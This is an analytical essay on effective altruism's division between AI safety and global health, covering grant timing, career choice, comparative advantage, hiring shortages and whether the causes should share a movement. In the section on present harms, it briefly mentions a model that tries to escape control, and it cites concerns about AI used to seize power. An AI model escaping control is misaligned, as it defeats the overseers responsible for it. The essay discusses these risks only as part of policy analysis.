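Coefficient Giving gave a secondary reason for spending faster. It expects that AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world vastly richer and reduce the need for global health donations. The sooner that might happen, the more urgent it is to buy malaria nets, because a child who dies of malaria in 2027 can't benefit from prosperity in 2035.

If a funder invests $1 at 5% interest, it has $1.05 next year. Suppose a bed net costs the same then and does the same good, unless AI has made it unnecessary or a catastrophe has made it useless. Spending now is better if the chance of either within the year is above about 4.8%, since 1.05 × (1 − 0.048) is about 1. By this calculation, a funder that puts the chance at 1% does better to wait, unless it has another reason to spend now.

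AI might help researchers develop a much better malaria vaccine several years before it makes poor countries rich. Money saved until the vaccine is available could protect more children per dollar, which is a reason to wait. Expectations about AI also affect the estimated value of a bed net today. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone in 2036, a two-year-old saved in 2027 gains nine years of life instead of perhaps sixty. If AI goes well, she may have a longer and richer life than GiveWell's model assumes.

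Short timelines make AI safety more urgent too. Coefficient Giving cites them as a reason for expanding its AI grants quickly, along with the expected wave of new donors and the time organisations need to grow. So the prospect of powerful AI soon is a reason to spend money sooner on both causes, but it doesn't settle how to divide this year's money between them.

### Did the $1 billion come at AI's expense?

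Some effective altruists thought the $1 billion for GiveWell was a mistake. One argued that over ten years, donations to AI safety, biosecurity or American democracy would do much more good than donations to global health. Others replied that Coefficient Giving was expanding in every area, so the money might not reduce funding for those causes. The critic then became much less opposed.

That reply is partly right. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that nearly every fund would have a larger budget in 2026, although the organisation still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The AI team says its main constraint is staff time, so it could not easily have spent another $825 million this year. Its grants already include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70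 million over two years for Redwood Research.

But money that the AI team can't spend in 2026 could stay invested until 2028, when the team may have more staff. So the causes compete for the same fortune over several years, even if they don't in any single year. Moskovitz and Tuna could have kept the money for AI safety. Whether they should have depends on how much good it would do there after new donors have arrived. If donations from AI company staff fill most of the funding gaps in AI safety, extra money saved for it now will achieve less.

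Spending $825 million at GiveWell's bar for cost-effectiveness does as much good as cutting the probability of human extinction by about 2 in 100,000, counting only people alive today. If AI safety already has $1 billion, and Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice as much good still holds, adding $825 million would increase what the AI budget achieves by about 20%. For that to match GiveWell's programmes, the first $1 billion would have to cut the risk by about 11 in 100,000. A donor who expects that much, or who gives substantial weight to future generations, has good reason to side with the critic. But Karnofsky was thinking of budgets in the tens of millions, and the field may now be able to use far more before its returns fall so steeply.

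Other critics accepted that the grants would do a great deal of good but worried about who would get the money and where it would come from. Large international charities can start using new money fastest because they already have the staff and legal arrangements, so smaller groups may miss out. The two largest funders in effective altruism now depend on the same uncertain source of wealth. One critic thought people giving thousands should keep supporting GiveWell, while those giving millions should help build new organisations. He runs a fund for mid-stage global health organisations, so he has an interest in that advice.

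Coefficient Giving has since launched other global health efforts, including a $165 million fund announced in September to help poorer countries keep essential health services running as foreign aid falls. In October 2026 it also linked its two largest causes by announcing that any shares it receives from charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies would normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. If one of those companies does well, the gains from an investment meant to make AI safer would then pay for bed nets.

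## Comparative advantage and the choice of a career

The best cause for a person's money can differ from the best cause for their work. A donor can move $10,000 from bed nets to AI safety in an afternoon, and an AI safety group can spend it like any other donation. But a malaria researcher who moves to AI safety can no longer use most of her expertise. She may need years to become useful in the new field, and she may never be as good at it as she was at malaria research. Even the LessWrong reader who associated effective altruism with bed nets accepted that some members might work on AI because it suited them.

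### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben are both looking for work, and we can measure how much good each would do in a year, using the same unit for either cause.

| | AI risk work | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana has an *absolute advantage* in both causes, because she would do either job better than Ben. If there is one post in each cause, Ana in health and Ben in AI produce 14 units, while the reverse produces 12. Ana would give up 2 units by taking the health post instead of the AI post, and Ben would give up 4. She therefore has a *comparative advantage* in health, meaning that she gives up the least by doing it of the people available. She should take the health post, even though she would do more good herself in AI.

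*Personal fit* is how well someone would do in a job compared with the people who usually do it. If those people produce 5 units a year in either cause, Ana would produce twice as much as they do in AI and 1.6 times as much in health. Her personal fit is better in AI, but her comparative advantage is still in health because comparative advantage depends on how much Ben would produce in the other job. *Replaceability* is how much of the work someone else would do if Ana turned the job down.

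If AI safety has room for both, both should work there, for a total of 16 units. In most real fields, a second worker adds something but less than the first. Suppose Ben, as the second person in AI safety, would achieve only a fraction of his 6 units. Joining Ana is still better than working in separate fields if that fraction is more than two thirds, because two thirds of 6 is 4, and 10 + 4 equals the 14 they produce apart.

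80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* concludes that comparative advantage matters when a closely coordinated group is filling a limited number of posts, and that otherwise people should take the job in which one more worker would do the most good. The article presents this as provisional research. In its example, Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 or 4. With one post in each, Dave should do research, for a total of 8 instead of 6, even though he is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach.

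Economics textbooks usually compare ratios, which would put Dave's comparative advantage in outreach. Comparing ratios suits countries that can shift workers gradually between making cloth and making wine. But Carlie and Dave each fill one whole post, and their results are already in the same unit, so their comparative advantage depends on how many units each gives up.

A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that comparative advantage matters less as a field grows. If 99 people already work in operations (the hiring, finance and administration that keep an organisation going), the hundredth still does some useful work. 80,000 Hours accepts that this may be true of large populations. AI safety now has room for many more researchers, so a newcomer often needn't worry about taking the only post. But a small organisation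 needs only one head of operations, so two candidates for that job are in much the same position as Ana and Ben.

Ana also has to predict what Ben will do. If she takes the health post and he becomes an accountant, the total is 8, but it would have been 10 if she had taken the AI post. Suppose the probability that Ben takes the other post is *p*, whichever one she chooses. Choosing health then gives 8 + 6*p* on average and choosing AI gives 10 + 2*p*, so health is better only if *p* is above one half. If she knows nothing about the other candidates, she may as well start with the job she would do most good in and adjust if she learns more, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours advises.

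### Would someone else do the job?

Members of the movement used to reason about jobs more simply. They argued that if Amy turned down a job at a charity, Bob would take it, so she would make a difference only if she was better than Bob. Many people concluded that they should earn money and donate it instead. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) apologised for 80,000 Hours' part in spreading this argument and said he wanted to "stamp it out".

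His first reason was that there may be no Bob. Charities in the movement often had posts they had long been trying to fill and donors ready to pay for good staff. Such a charity hires anyone above a certain standard, so a good applicant displaces nobody. The previous summer, 80,000 Hours had asked 12 organisations how large an annual donation they would value as much as a worker. The amounts were more than most people could give. Organisations that want more applicants have a reason to say staff are valuable, and Todd admitted that the amounts might be too high.

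If Bob does exist, he probably wants to do good too, so when Amy takes the job, he takes a second one, which frees someone else for a third. The chain ends when somebody fills a post that would have stayed empty, or takes the best opportunity nobody had yet taken up. Todd had seen people turn down a job because they thought they were replaceable, after which someone had to leave a similarly important role to fill it. He still called the full analysis an unsolved problem. The analysis also depends on Bob's aims. If he would otherwise have taken an ordinary corporate job, Amy can mostly ignore where he goes next.

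The old rule fails badly for Ben. Ana would do either job better than he would, so under it he should take neither. Ana then takes the AI post, and the total is 10. If Ben takes the AI post instead, Ana can move to health, and the total rises to 14.

### Earning to give

*Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the pay. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt were each deciding whether to run it or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more. Matt became one of its largest early donors and gave several new charities their first funding. Todd said that 80,000 Hours would never have existed if both had gone to earn money.

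High earners shouldn't always earn to give, though people often assume they should. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. In this example, each Carlie can produce 3 units of good working directly on a problem or donate $4 from a paid job. Each Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only 60. The Carlies should do the direct work because they produce three times as much as the Daves there, but can donate only twice as much.

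The same article says that some people doing direct work in the movement could have donated over $500,000 a year. A lawyer who could donate $100,000 is rich by most standards, but she may be an ordinary earner among the people who might do the same direct work.

Willingness to give also varies. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* described a poll in which about half of effective altruists said they would find it easier to work for a nonprofit on $40,000 than to earn $160,000 and donate $80,000. The second option leaves twice as much to live on before tax, but the commenter guessed that people dislike parting with money once they have it. Someone who would happily give away half her salary may underestimate how rare she is and how useful she would be as a donor.

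### When people disagree about the causes

In the sum for Ana and Ben, a unit of AI work was worth the same as a unit of health work. Suppose it is instead worth *k* times as much. Ana in health and Ben in AI then produce 8 + 6*k*, and the reverse produces 2 + 10*k*. The first total is larger only if *k* is below 1.5. Someone who thinks AI work is worth twice as much as health work will therefore send Ana to AI, and someone who thinks it is worth thousands of times as much will send her there even if she were a hundred times better at malaria control.

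*Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes a case in which people can cooperate without settling which cause matters more. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning but cares most about farm animals. Bettina trained as an economist and has campaigned for farm animals, but she now thinks AI matters more. If each works on her favourite cause, each does a job the other would do better, so the essay suggests that they swap. Say Allison would produce 3 units of work for animals or 6 for AI safety, and Bettina the reverse. After the swap, each cause gets 6 units instead of 3, so both women have reason to be pleased, however they weigh one cause against the other. The example also works with malaria in place of farm animals.

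This argument cannot show that either cause is worth anyone's time. The same calculation would favor a swap between two people in useless jobs if each were better at the other's. If AI safety research achieves nothing, the swap still doubles the work for animals, but Allison's years are wasted, and the two women would have produced 9 units if both had worked for animals. If the research does harm, putting a better researcher on it probably makes the harm worse. Whether the causes are worth working on depends on the evidence about malaria and AI, and on how much future people count.

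Even where both causes are worthwhile, the two women have to trust each other for a long time. Someone who gives up meat in return for another person's donations to a poverty charity can start eating meat again if the donations stop. But if Bettina loses interest after six years, Allison will have spent those years in AI safety and may have little to offer an animal charity. One commenter advised people considering such a trade to make sure that neither would lose much more than the other by withdrawing. Another pointed out that a fair match would be hard to find, since two people who want to swap causes may differ greatly in ability.

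Because explicit swaps are so awkward, the essay mainly suggests a looser norm, in which members take the job that suits them and trust others to do the same. A critic thought this would push people towards causes that were already popular in the movement, because each person who works on a cause also makes it look more important. The critic would accept only explicit trades on favourable terms.

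Motivation may be a bigger obstacle. The essay's author thought people could learn to care about a new cause, since many effective altruists had already changed causes at least once. But one commenter had struggled for motivation in an earlier public health job, despite believing it worthwhile. This commenter now worked on pandemics while thinking AI was the larger risk, and found it much easier to trade off AI against another danger to humanity's future than against a cause that seemed far less important. Someone else replied that this was a problem for researchers, and that a good accountant or software developer may not need a firm view on which cause is best.

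Donations can partly replace a swap. If Allison takes an AI safety job, a donor could compensate her by giving to animal charities, though the donor might stop after a year and leave her in an awkward position. She could avoid that risk by giving part of her own salary to those charities. An engineer who cares most about malaria could likewise work on AI safety and donate part of their salary for bed nets.

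80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends a milder kind of compromise. Suppose you value one option at 10 and another at 11, while the other people in your community value them at 30 and 10. You should usually take the first, because you lose only 1 by your estimate and they gain 20 by theirs. They may return the favour, and their strong preference is some evidence that you have misjudged the options. This is sensible when you give up little, but a longtermist who believes she would do a thousand times as much good in AI would give up far more than one unit in eleven by working in global health.

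### 80,000 Hours' turn to AI

Until 2025, 80,000 Hours published new research on careers in many causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and would probably publish no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. Its old articles would stay online but be less prominent, and its job board would still list jobs in other causes, with a higher standard for including them.

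80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so narrowing its work to AI did not change its order of priorities. Its two main reasons for narrowing were that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, and that people could still influence the laws and norms around it. It also lacked the staff to cover AI safety well while still covering everything else. The original announcement said AGI was plausible by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now considered arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

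The announcement says that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now involve AI, but that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on it. These claims are compatible because the best posts may be in AI and still be out of reach for most readers, or a bad match for them. 80,000 Hours has suggested that even a movement whose members all agreed on the top priority might put only about 40% of its people there. Some of the rest would explore neglected areas, and about 10% would go to areas with a high probability of success. It warned that any of these shares could be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

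80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might not pay off, and acknowledged that it would leave other causes more neglected. It referred readers to other sources, such as Probably Good for broader careers advice. If a student finds few recent 80,000 Hours articles on malaria careers, that reflects how the organisation spends its staff time and is little evidence about whether those careers have become less valuable. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours in 2023 was Coefficient Giving, which funds both causes but has been expanding its AI work quickly. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but the student might reasonably want a second opinion.

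### Shortages and rejections

By 2026 grantmakers, who find projects, judge them and decide which to fund, were among the scarcest workers in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, repeats an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. Together they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to examine them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) calculates that the field would need dozens more grantmakers even if annual giving only doubled, and reports that several funders were worried about finding them.

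The estimate comes from Julian Hazell, who had just spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, he argues that people with a good knowledge of AI safety underrate grantmaking compared with research or policy. He also lists its drawbacks, including work that few people see and having to refuse applicants. Like most people who write about this shortage, he works in grantmaking.

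Sources disagree about who can do grantmaking. 80,000 Hours has advised people to become good at something else in the field first, but Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school. Critics complain that few AI policy grantmakers have ever done political advocacy. A grantmaker interviewed for the hiring review replied that advocates learn little from experience, because they rarely find out whether a policy reduced the risk. If that is right, the defence is awkward, because grantmakers will rarely find out either.

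Beginners can struggle to find jobs in AI safety despite the staff shortage. Many AI safety research fellowships, which train people for a few months, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review forecast that they would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, many of whom will need supervision from senior researchers, who are hard to find. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight organisations on one day in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, but many senior jobs are never advertised, so the share of all jobs open to beginners may be even lower.

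An organisation can be short of staff and still reject hundreds of people if almost none of them can do the job without supervision. So the shortage of research managers offers little opportunity to a new graduate, but it could offer a great deal to a scientist who has run a laboratory for ten years, especially as a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

Successful applicants to a fellowship may be hard to replace even when its acceptance rate is low. If a fellowship fills all of its 30 places from 1,000 applicants, the thirty-first is probably nearly as good as the thirtieth, but the review found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. It doesn't establish why, though it suggests that some policy fellowships may struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. Where that is the reason, anyone who does meet them takes a place that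 would have stayed empty, as Todd described for charity jobs. Selection is also fairly random, because even the best ways of assessing candidates predict their performance only moderately well, so a single rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the field.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, and its author had been in the field for only four months. Shortages can also end before people finish training for them. At different times the movement has called for donors, web developers, AI strategy researchers and operations staff. One commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* imagined a person who takes an operations job because the movement needs operations staff, although he is even better at research. A few years later a stronger operations manager joins, but by then he finds it hard to return to research.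 He should have asked what would be scarce over his whole career. Few people can predict that, which is a reason to prefer skills that stay useful after a particular shortage ends.

### An epidemiologist, an engineer and a high earner

A hypothetical malaria epidemiologist has spent twelve years predicting where outbreaks will occur. 80,000 Hours estimates that a year at a charity such as the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. This estimate compares jobs and doesn't measure how much she adds to hers. She may add little by staying if her health ministry has several good candidates to replace her, but if it has none, her leaving could set its malaria programme back by years.

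She would start in AI alignment as a beginner among thousands of applicants. She has a much better chance in pandemic preparedness, where her training is useful. The doctor Greg Lewis made a similar move after researching how many lives doctors save. Todd reported that Lewis thought AI might be the higher priority in general, but that public health was his comparative advantage. If she comes to believe AI is the greater danger, she can also keep her malaria job and donate to AI safety.

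A machine-learning engineer's skills are useful in AI safety from the first week. Weronika (2026) counted 3,654 AI safety and security posts that 80,000 Hours had advertised over three years. Of these, 43% listed research skills and 21% listed software engineering. At the large AI companies, 39% listed software engineering and 49% listed information security (protecting systems from theft and attack). The count covers only jobs that 80,000 Hours chose to advertise, and it doesn't show how many qualified people applied for each.

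Even so, the engineer may not have a comparative advantage in research. The movement has many mathematicians and programmers but fewer good managers and operations staff. An engineer who has led a team of twenty may do more good by managing researchers than by joining them. If she considers a job at one of the companies building advanced AI, she should also ask whether her work would speed up the systems she is worried about. 80,000 Hours says staff at these companies can do a great deal of harm by accident. A global health charity might also use her programming skills, but it probably has fewer posts for them.

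The third person could donate $200,000 a year from a job in finance. At about $4,100 per death averted, as with GiveWell's Congo grant, that would prevent about 49 deaths a year. Her money could also be useful in AI safety, particularly for projects that Coefficient Giving can't or won't fund. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, so a project it turns down may have few other funders.

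She might do more good as a grantmaker. If she directed $10 million a year, making that money do 2% more good would be worth as much as her whole donation. That seems a modest improvement, and it could be much larger if the money would otherwise sit unspent. But her effect could be negative if she displaced a better candidate or funded bad projects that someone else would have turned down. Before leaving finance, she could ask a foundation to let her assess a few applications and compare her judgements with those of its staff. If she turns out to be bad at it, she can keep donating, and she can switch her money from AI to nets next year if the evidence changes.

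## Whether the two kinds of work should share one movement

For over a decade, people working on global health and on AI risk have shared the name "effective altruism", along with conferences, student groups and some large donors. But a malaria epidemiologist and an AI safety engineer could each do valuable work without ever meeting, and both causes could deserve support yet do better as separate movements.

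### The big tent

After Dylan Matthews complained in 2015 that AI was displacing global poverty within effective altruism, two staff members of the Centre for Effective Altruism published a reply calling the movement a "big tent" for people who want to make the biggest difference they can, whichever problem they choose. They said that members focused on AI were a minority, and that dismissing global poverty as a rounding error was indefensible. The case for a big tent does not depend on AI being a minority interest, which it no longer is.

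One advantage of a shared movement is that people can change their minds without leaving. If a student joins a group that only raises money for malaria nets and then decides that AI matters more, she has to start again with people she doesn't know. In a mixed group, she can debate the question with people who know both fields. Someone who joined to do the most good also has a reason to look for another problem if her first choice proves mistaken, while someone recruited purely by fear of AI may stop contributing altogether.

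People do switch between the two causes, mostly from global health to existential risk. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) quotes a member who came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept the case for working on existential risk. The report on the 2017 survey of members suggests that newcomers typically start with poverty and branch out later. A malaria charity might reasonably worry about losing supporters this way.

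Some money flows the other way. At the movement's 2025 conference in New York, 41 people pledged a tenth of their income, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). Giving What We Can estimates that each pledge adds $15,000 in donations that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so these pledges would add about $600,000, though not all of it will go to global health. The group's annual review of giving, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei took the pledge as a student. Others now growing rich from AI have given through GiveWell for years. Some of them might never have thought about malaria if the movement had been concerned only with AI.

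Members can also criticise one another's assumptions. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that respondents on average somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from members who prioritise different broad causes, though anyone who learned nothing may have left before the survey. But criticism requires some respect. Gregory Lewis, the doctor who moved into pandemic work, wrote in 2016 that members focused on the far future were generally cleverer and better informed than those focused on global poverty, with many exceptions. A malaria specialist who reads that may leave the movement instead of arguing.

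MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reports another argument for keeping AI in the movement. Colleagues have told him that people with the movement's habits of mind are far more useful in AI safety than other technical researchers, because they look at the whole problem and work on whatever others have missed. He says many of his examples are too sensitive to publish, and the ones he gives are a list of successful people. To show that the movement made the difference, he would need to compare them with equally able outsiders.

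### The case for separating

People can argue for either cause without relying on the other. GiveWell can justify a grant for malaria nets without mentioning AI, and Neel Nanda can argue for AI safety without mentioning nets or people in the far future. A donor who accepts only one of these arguments may wonder why the same movement promotes both causes.

In 2022 a member's forum post, "Effective Altruism is No Longer the Right Name for the Movement", proposed a split because the author thought the combination hurt both sides. Like Nanda, the author wanted to make the case for preventing a catastrophe without first asking people to care about the far future. The author also thought that people who would happily fund bed nets or animal welfare were leaving when they heard about the far future. Some insiders were reportedly trying to use only the initials EA, which the author considered a poor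 solution.

One question was whether work against a danger that threatens everyone, including the worker, counts as altruism. A commenter answered with a calculation. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, the whole field removes a tenth of it, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. Her work then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in a million. That would save thousands of lives in expectation, but it would improve her own safety only about as much as skipping one long bicycle ride. Nobody would choose a career for so small a personal benefit, so "altruism" seems a fair word.

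Another commenter pointed out that the causes left after removing AI risk don't fit together either. Some economists who work on poverty think concern for farm animals is nonsense, while some vegans care about worms. If a poor fit were enough reason to split the movement, global health and animal welfare would have to separate too.

The claim that AI puts off donors to bed nets is plausible but poorly tested. Several people who favoured AI work believed it in 2015, but they were guessing. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought existential risk could not be the movement's public face, and Scott Alexander thought its supporters should keep rather quiet about it in public. By Moore's rough count, the number of people giving through the movement's fundraising groups rose from about 69,000 in 2024 to 86,000 in 2025, so donors are not leaving in general. The count doesn't show how many people stayed away, and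 cuts to government aid may have brought in some of the new donors.

A shared name also spreads reputational damage from one part of the movement to the others. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in 2022. Its Future Fund had supported work on the long-term future, but the collapse also embarrassed people distributing mosquito nets, who had nothing to do with the exchange. Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, and one job applicant told staff she had been reluctant to have effective altruism on her CV.

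### Nets for the public, AI for insiders

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that from the start the movement's leaders presented it to the public as a campaign against global poverty, while their own priority was existential risk, especially from AI. She says vague language made this possible. Newcomers took "impartiality", for example, to mean caring about people in distant countries, while insiders took it to mean caring about people in the distant future. The Centre for Effective Altruism described recruitment as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom. In her view, the movement used poverty to attract the large audience and introduced AI risk to people as they became more committed.

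She bases this on 4,836 public texts, chosen from a collection of more than 12,000 and mostly written between 2006 and 2022. They include forum posts, web pages, talks, tax forms and grant records. She read the movement's forums for four years without taking part and interviewed nobody, because she expected members to be less candid with an outsider than with one another.

Some of her findings are damning. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, told a school student that the planned careers service was right to talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his fundraising group put the long-term future first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. A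 former employee of one of the movement's organisations was disturbed to hear people say, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to get people in the door.

So some influential people did what Gleiberman describes, and some newcomers felt tricked. But the quotations don't show that the whole movement planned this. She gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about how to present the movement, where talk of tactics is most likely to appear, so we can't tell from her sample how common such talk was. Other insiders objected to the tactic. The blogger Ozy Brennan, for example, urged members to name whichever cause they really thought best, even if it put people off.

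Effective altruists also discussed their concern with the far future openly, though Gleiberman calls this agenda "hidden in plain sight". Luke Muehlhauser listed the far future among the movement's main causes in 2013. Peter Singer's 2015 book for the general public, *The Most Good You Can Do*, has a final chapter on existential risk and MIRI's case for safe AI, as Gleiberman acknowledges in a footnote.

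Her argument is hard to disprove in one respect. When leaders say that the movement is open to any cause, she counts the statement as a source of plausible deniability, so she can treat both openness and concealment as evidence for her view. The movement's spending is an easier test. If poverty were only bait, leaders would spend just enough on it to protect the movement's reputation. By Moore's estimate, about half of the roughly $2 billion that the movement's organisations moved in 2025 went to global health, which seems more than reputation would require, and about 30% went to reducing catastrophic risks. However, Oliver Habryka, who has helped to run two funds for long-term causes, wrote in 2021 that his main reason for not wanting the movement to focus entirely on the long term was that it would break implicit promises to outsiders.

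A survey of people who joined because of poverty would also help test the charge. If most said they had known about AI from the beginning, or didn't mind finding out later, the charge would be much weaker. Gleiberman quotes people with each experience but has no count of either.

### How members rank the causes

The 2024 survey gives a rough idea of whether insiders care mostly about AI. About 1,850 people rated how much priority each cause should get in allocating resources, on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". The table uses Pedersen and Moss's figures.

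| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

In 2015 global health and poverty clearly ranked first, but AI has since caught up. Climate change fell from the top five causes in the *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* to near the bottom by 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), a summary from the research group that publishes the survey, shows sharp disagreement about climate change. Over a third of respondents put it near the top, and a similar share thought it should get little or nothing.

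Another question asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Respondents who called themselves highly or considerably engaged gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% to long-term causes and 45.8% to near-term human ones. Gleiberman is therefore right that committed members lean further towards the long term. But committed members who regarded poverty as a recruiting tool would be unlikely to give near-term human causes such a large share, unless they were answering to make a good impression.

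The survey doesn't show why engagement is correlated with cause preference. Deeper involvement may change people's minds, or people who care most about poverty may become less involved. It also can't show what a few dozen leaders and funders think, because "engaged" includes anyone who described themselves that way. In a separate survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, members seemed lukewarm about the movement's shift towards long-term causes, which is some evidence against the view that the whole inner circle wanted it.

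### Members' interests and AI money

Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* argues that the movement turned to AI because of who its members are. It says many longtermists are technologists enamoured with AI, who unsurprisingly rank its dangers above all others. Matthews made a similar complaint about computer scientists in 2015.

People who build software probably find it easier to imagine software taking over the world. But enthusiasm for AI can at least as easily lead people to dismiss the danger as nonsense, and many enthusiasts do. Using the 2024 survey, Pedersen and Moss looked at age, sex, ethnicity, student status, year of joining and engagement. Only engagement made much difference to how people divided resources, though men gave very slightly more to long-term causes. This is a weak test of whether members' backgrounds shape their priorities, because the analysis left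 out occupation. It also compared members only with one another, so a movement founded by nurses, for example, might still have chosen differently.

Karnofsky admitted a related problem in a 2016 essay that Quillette quotes. He wrote that close ties among people working on the same cause could greatly raise the risk of losing objectivity, but he thought a funder looking for neglected ideas had to accept that risk. In AI, those ties are now financial as well. MacAskill estimates that a technical safety researcher at some employers could start on about $1 million a year, including shares, while people who campaign in public earn much less and attract more hatred. A member who concludes that technical research matters most may be right, but he should notice that it is also better paid.

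Some spending has benefited members more directly. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, to host events. Gleiberman found that Open Philanthropy gave $22.8 million for the purchase and renovations. At $4,100 per death averted, the figure for GiveWell's Congo grant, that sum would have prevented more than 5,500 deaths. Good workshops might conceivably do more good than that, but the people who would attend them are poor judges of whether they do.

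The conflict of interest will grow as people enriched by AI companies become larger donors. For example, a research group deciding whether to call for a halt to training the most powerful models might have two main donors who hold Anthropic shares. A halt would make those shares less valuable. The donors may never mention this, and may even favour a halt, but the director knows she needs their money to pay next year's salaries. She might instead choose to study how to make models follow instructions, which is useful for safety and also helps AI companies sell their models.

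This conflict mostly affects which AI work gets done and has little bearing on whether AI deserves money that could go to nets. The Against Malaria Foundation can take the same donors' money without this conflict because distributing nets doesn't affect Anthropic's share price. Splitting the movement could make the problem worse by leaving AI groups with fewer supporters who have no stake in the companies. It would help more if donors disclosed their holdings and promised several years of funding in advance. Independent assessment would help too, but Moore knew of several grantmakers covering AI risks and only one charity evaluator, Founders Pledge.

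### Attention for present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from those suffering now. A critic in Quillette calls diverting attention and resources from global health an enormous gamble, because it will make many lives poorer, sicker and shorter to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Other critics worry that politicians preoccupied with superintelligence will ignore the harm that existing AI systems do through fraud, surveillance or biased decisions.

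The strength of this argument depends on what people are competing for. Total donations can grow. According to Moore, the share of the movement's money going to catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30% in 2025, yet GiveWell raised about $490 million that year from donors other than Coefficient Giving, more than double its usual total. It might have raised even more in a movement that never mentioned AI, but there is no sign that it was short of money.

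The supply of careers and staff time is closer to fixed. A biologist who spends her thirties on AI policy can't also spend them on malaria vaccines. 80,000 Hours has turned to AI and now researches little else. Here the critics are right that one cause gains what the other loses, though they may be wrong about which cause should get the biologist.

AI's present harms and its existential risks sometimes need the same remedies. A rule that made developers test systems before release and report accidents could catch both a model that helps fraudsters and one that tries to escape control. MacAskill wants the movement to take on more of these problems, including AI-driven persuasion, threats to democracy and the use of AI to seize power. He also wants people in global development to work out how the poor could share in the gains from AI.

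### What the organisations share now

The Centre for Effective Altruism committed in 2024 to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting the movement's way of choosing causes more than any one cause. Its board had been open to other directions while looking for a new chief executive. The number of people engaging with the centre's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of decline.

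MacAskill supports the approach but worries that members use it as an excuse to keep the same causes. He sees some people treating effective altruism as a legacy movement that AI safety will replace, and others wanting to return to global health, animals and giving. He wants the movement to make the arrival of highly capable AI a major focus, though far from the only one, and suggests that perhaps half of its online public debate should be about that. If members followed this advice, outsiders would associate the name with AI even more than they do now, which supporters of a split fear would harm bed-net charities.

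The two kinds of work are already partly separate. AI safety has its own training fellowships, and AI safety student groups are displacing effective altruism groups on many campuses. People from every cause still meet at the large EA Global conferences, but Giving What We Can also holds a yearly summit for organisations that raise and direct donations. A student who wants careers advice beyond AI can go to Probably Good instead of 80,000 Hours.

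Donors can choose a cause too. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs separate funds for global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure. Each fund needs its own staff. The animal fund, which has a full-time chair, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The others were mostly being maintained until the Centre could hire people to lead them. Rethink Priorities has launched a fund that divides gifts across causes for donors who would rather not choose.

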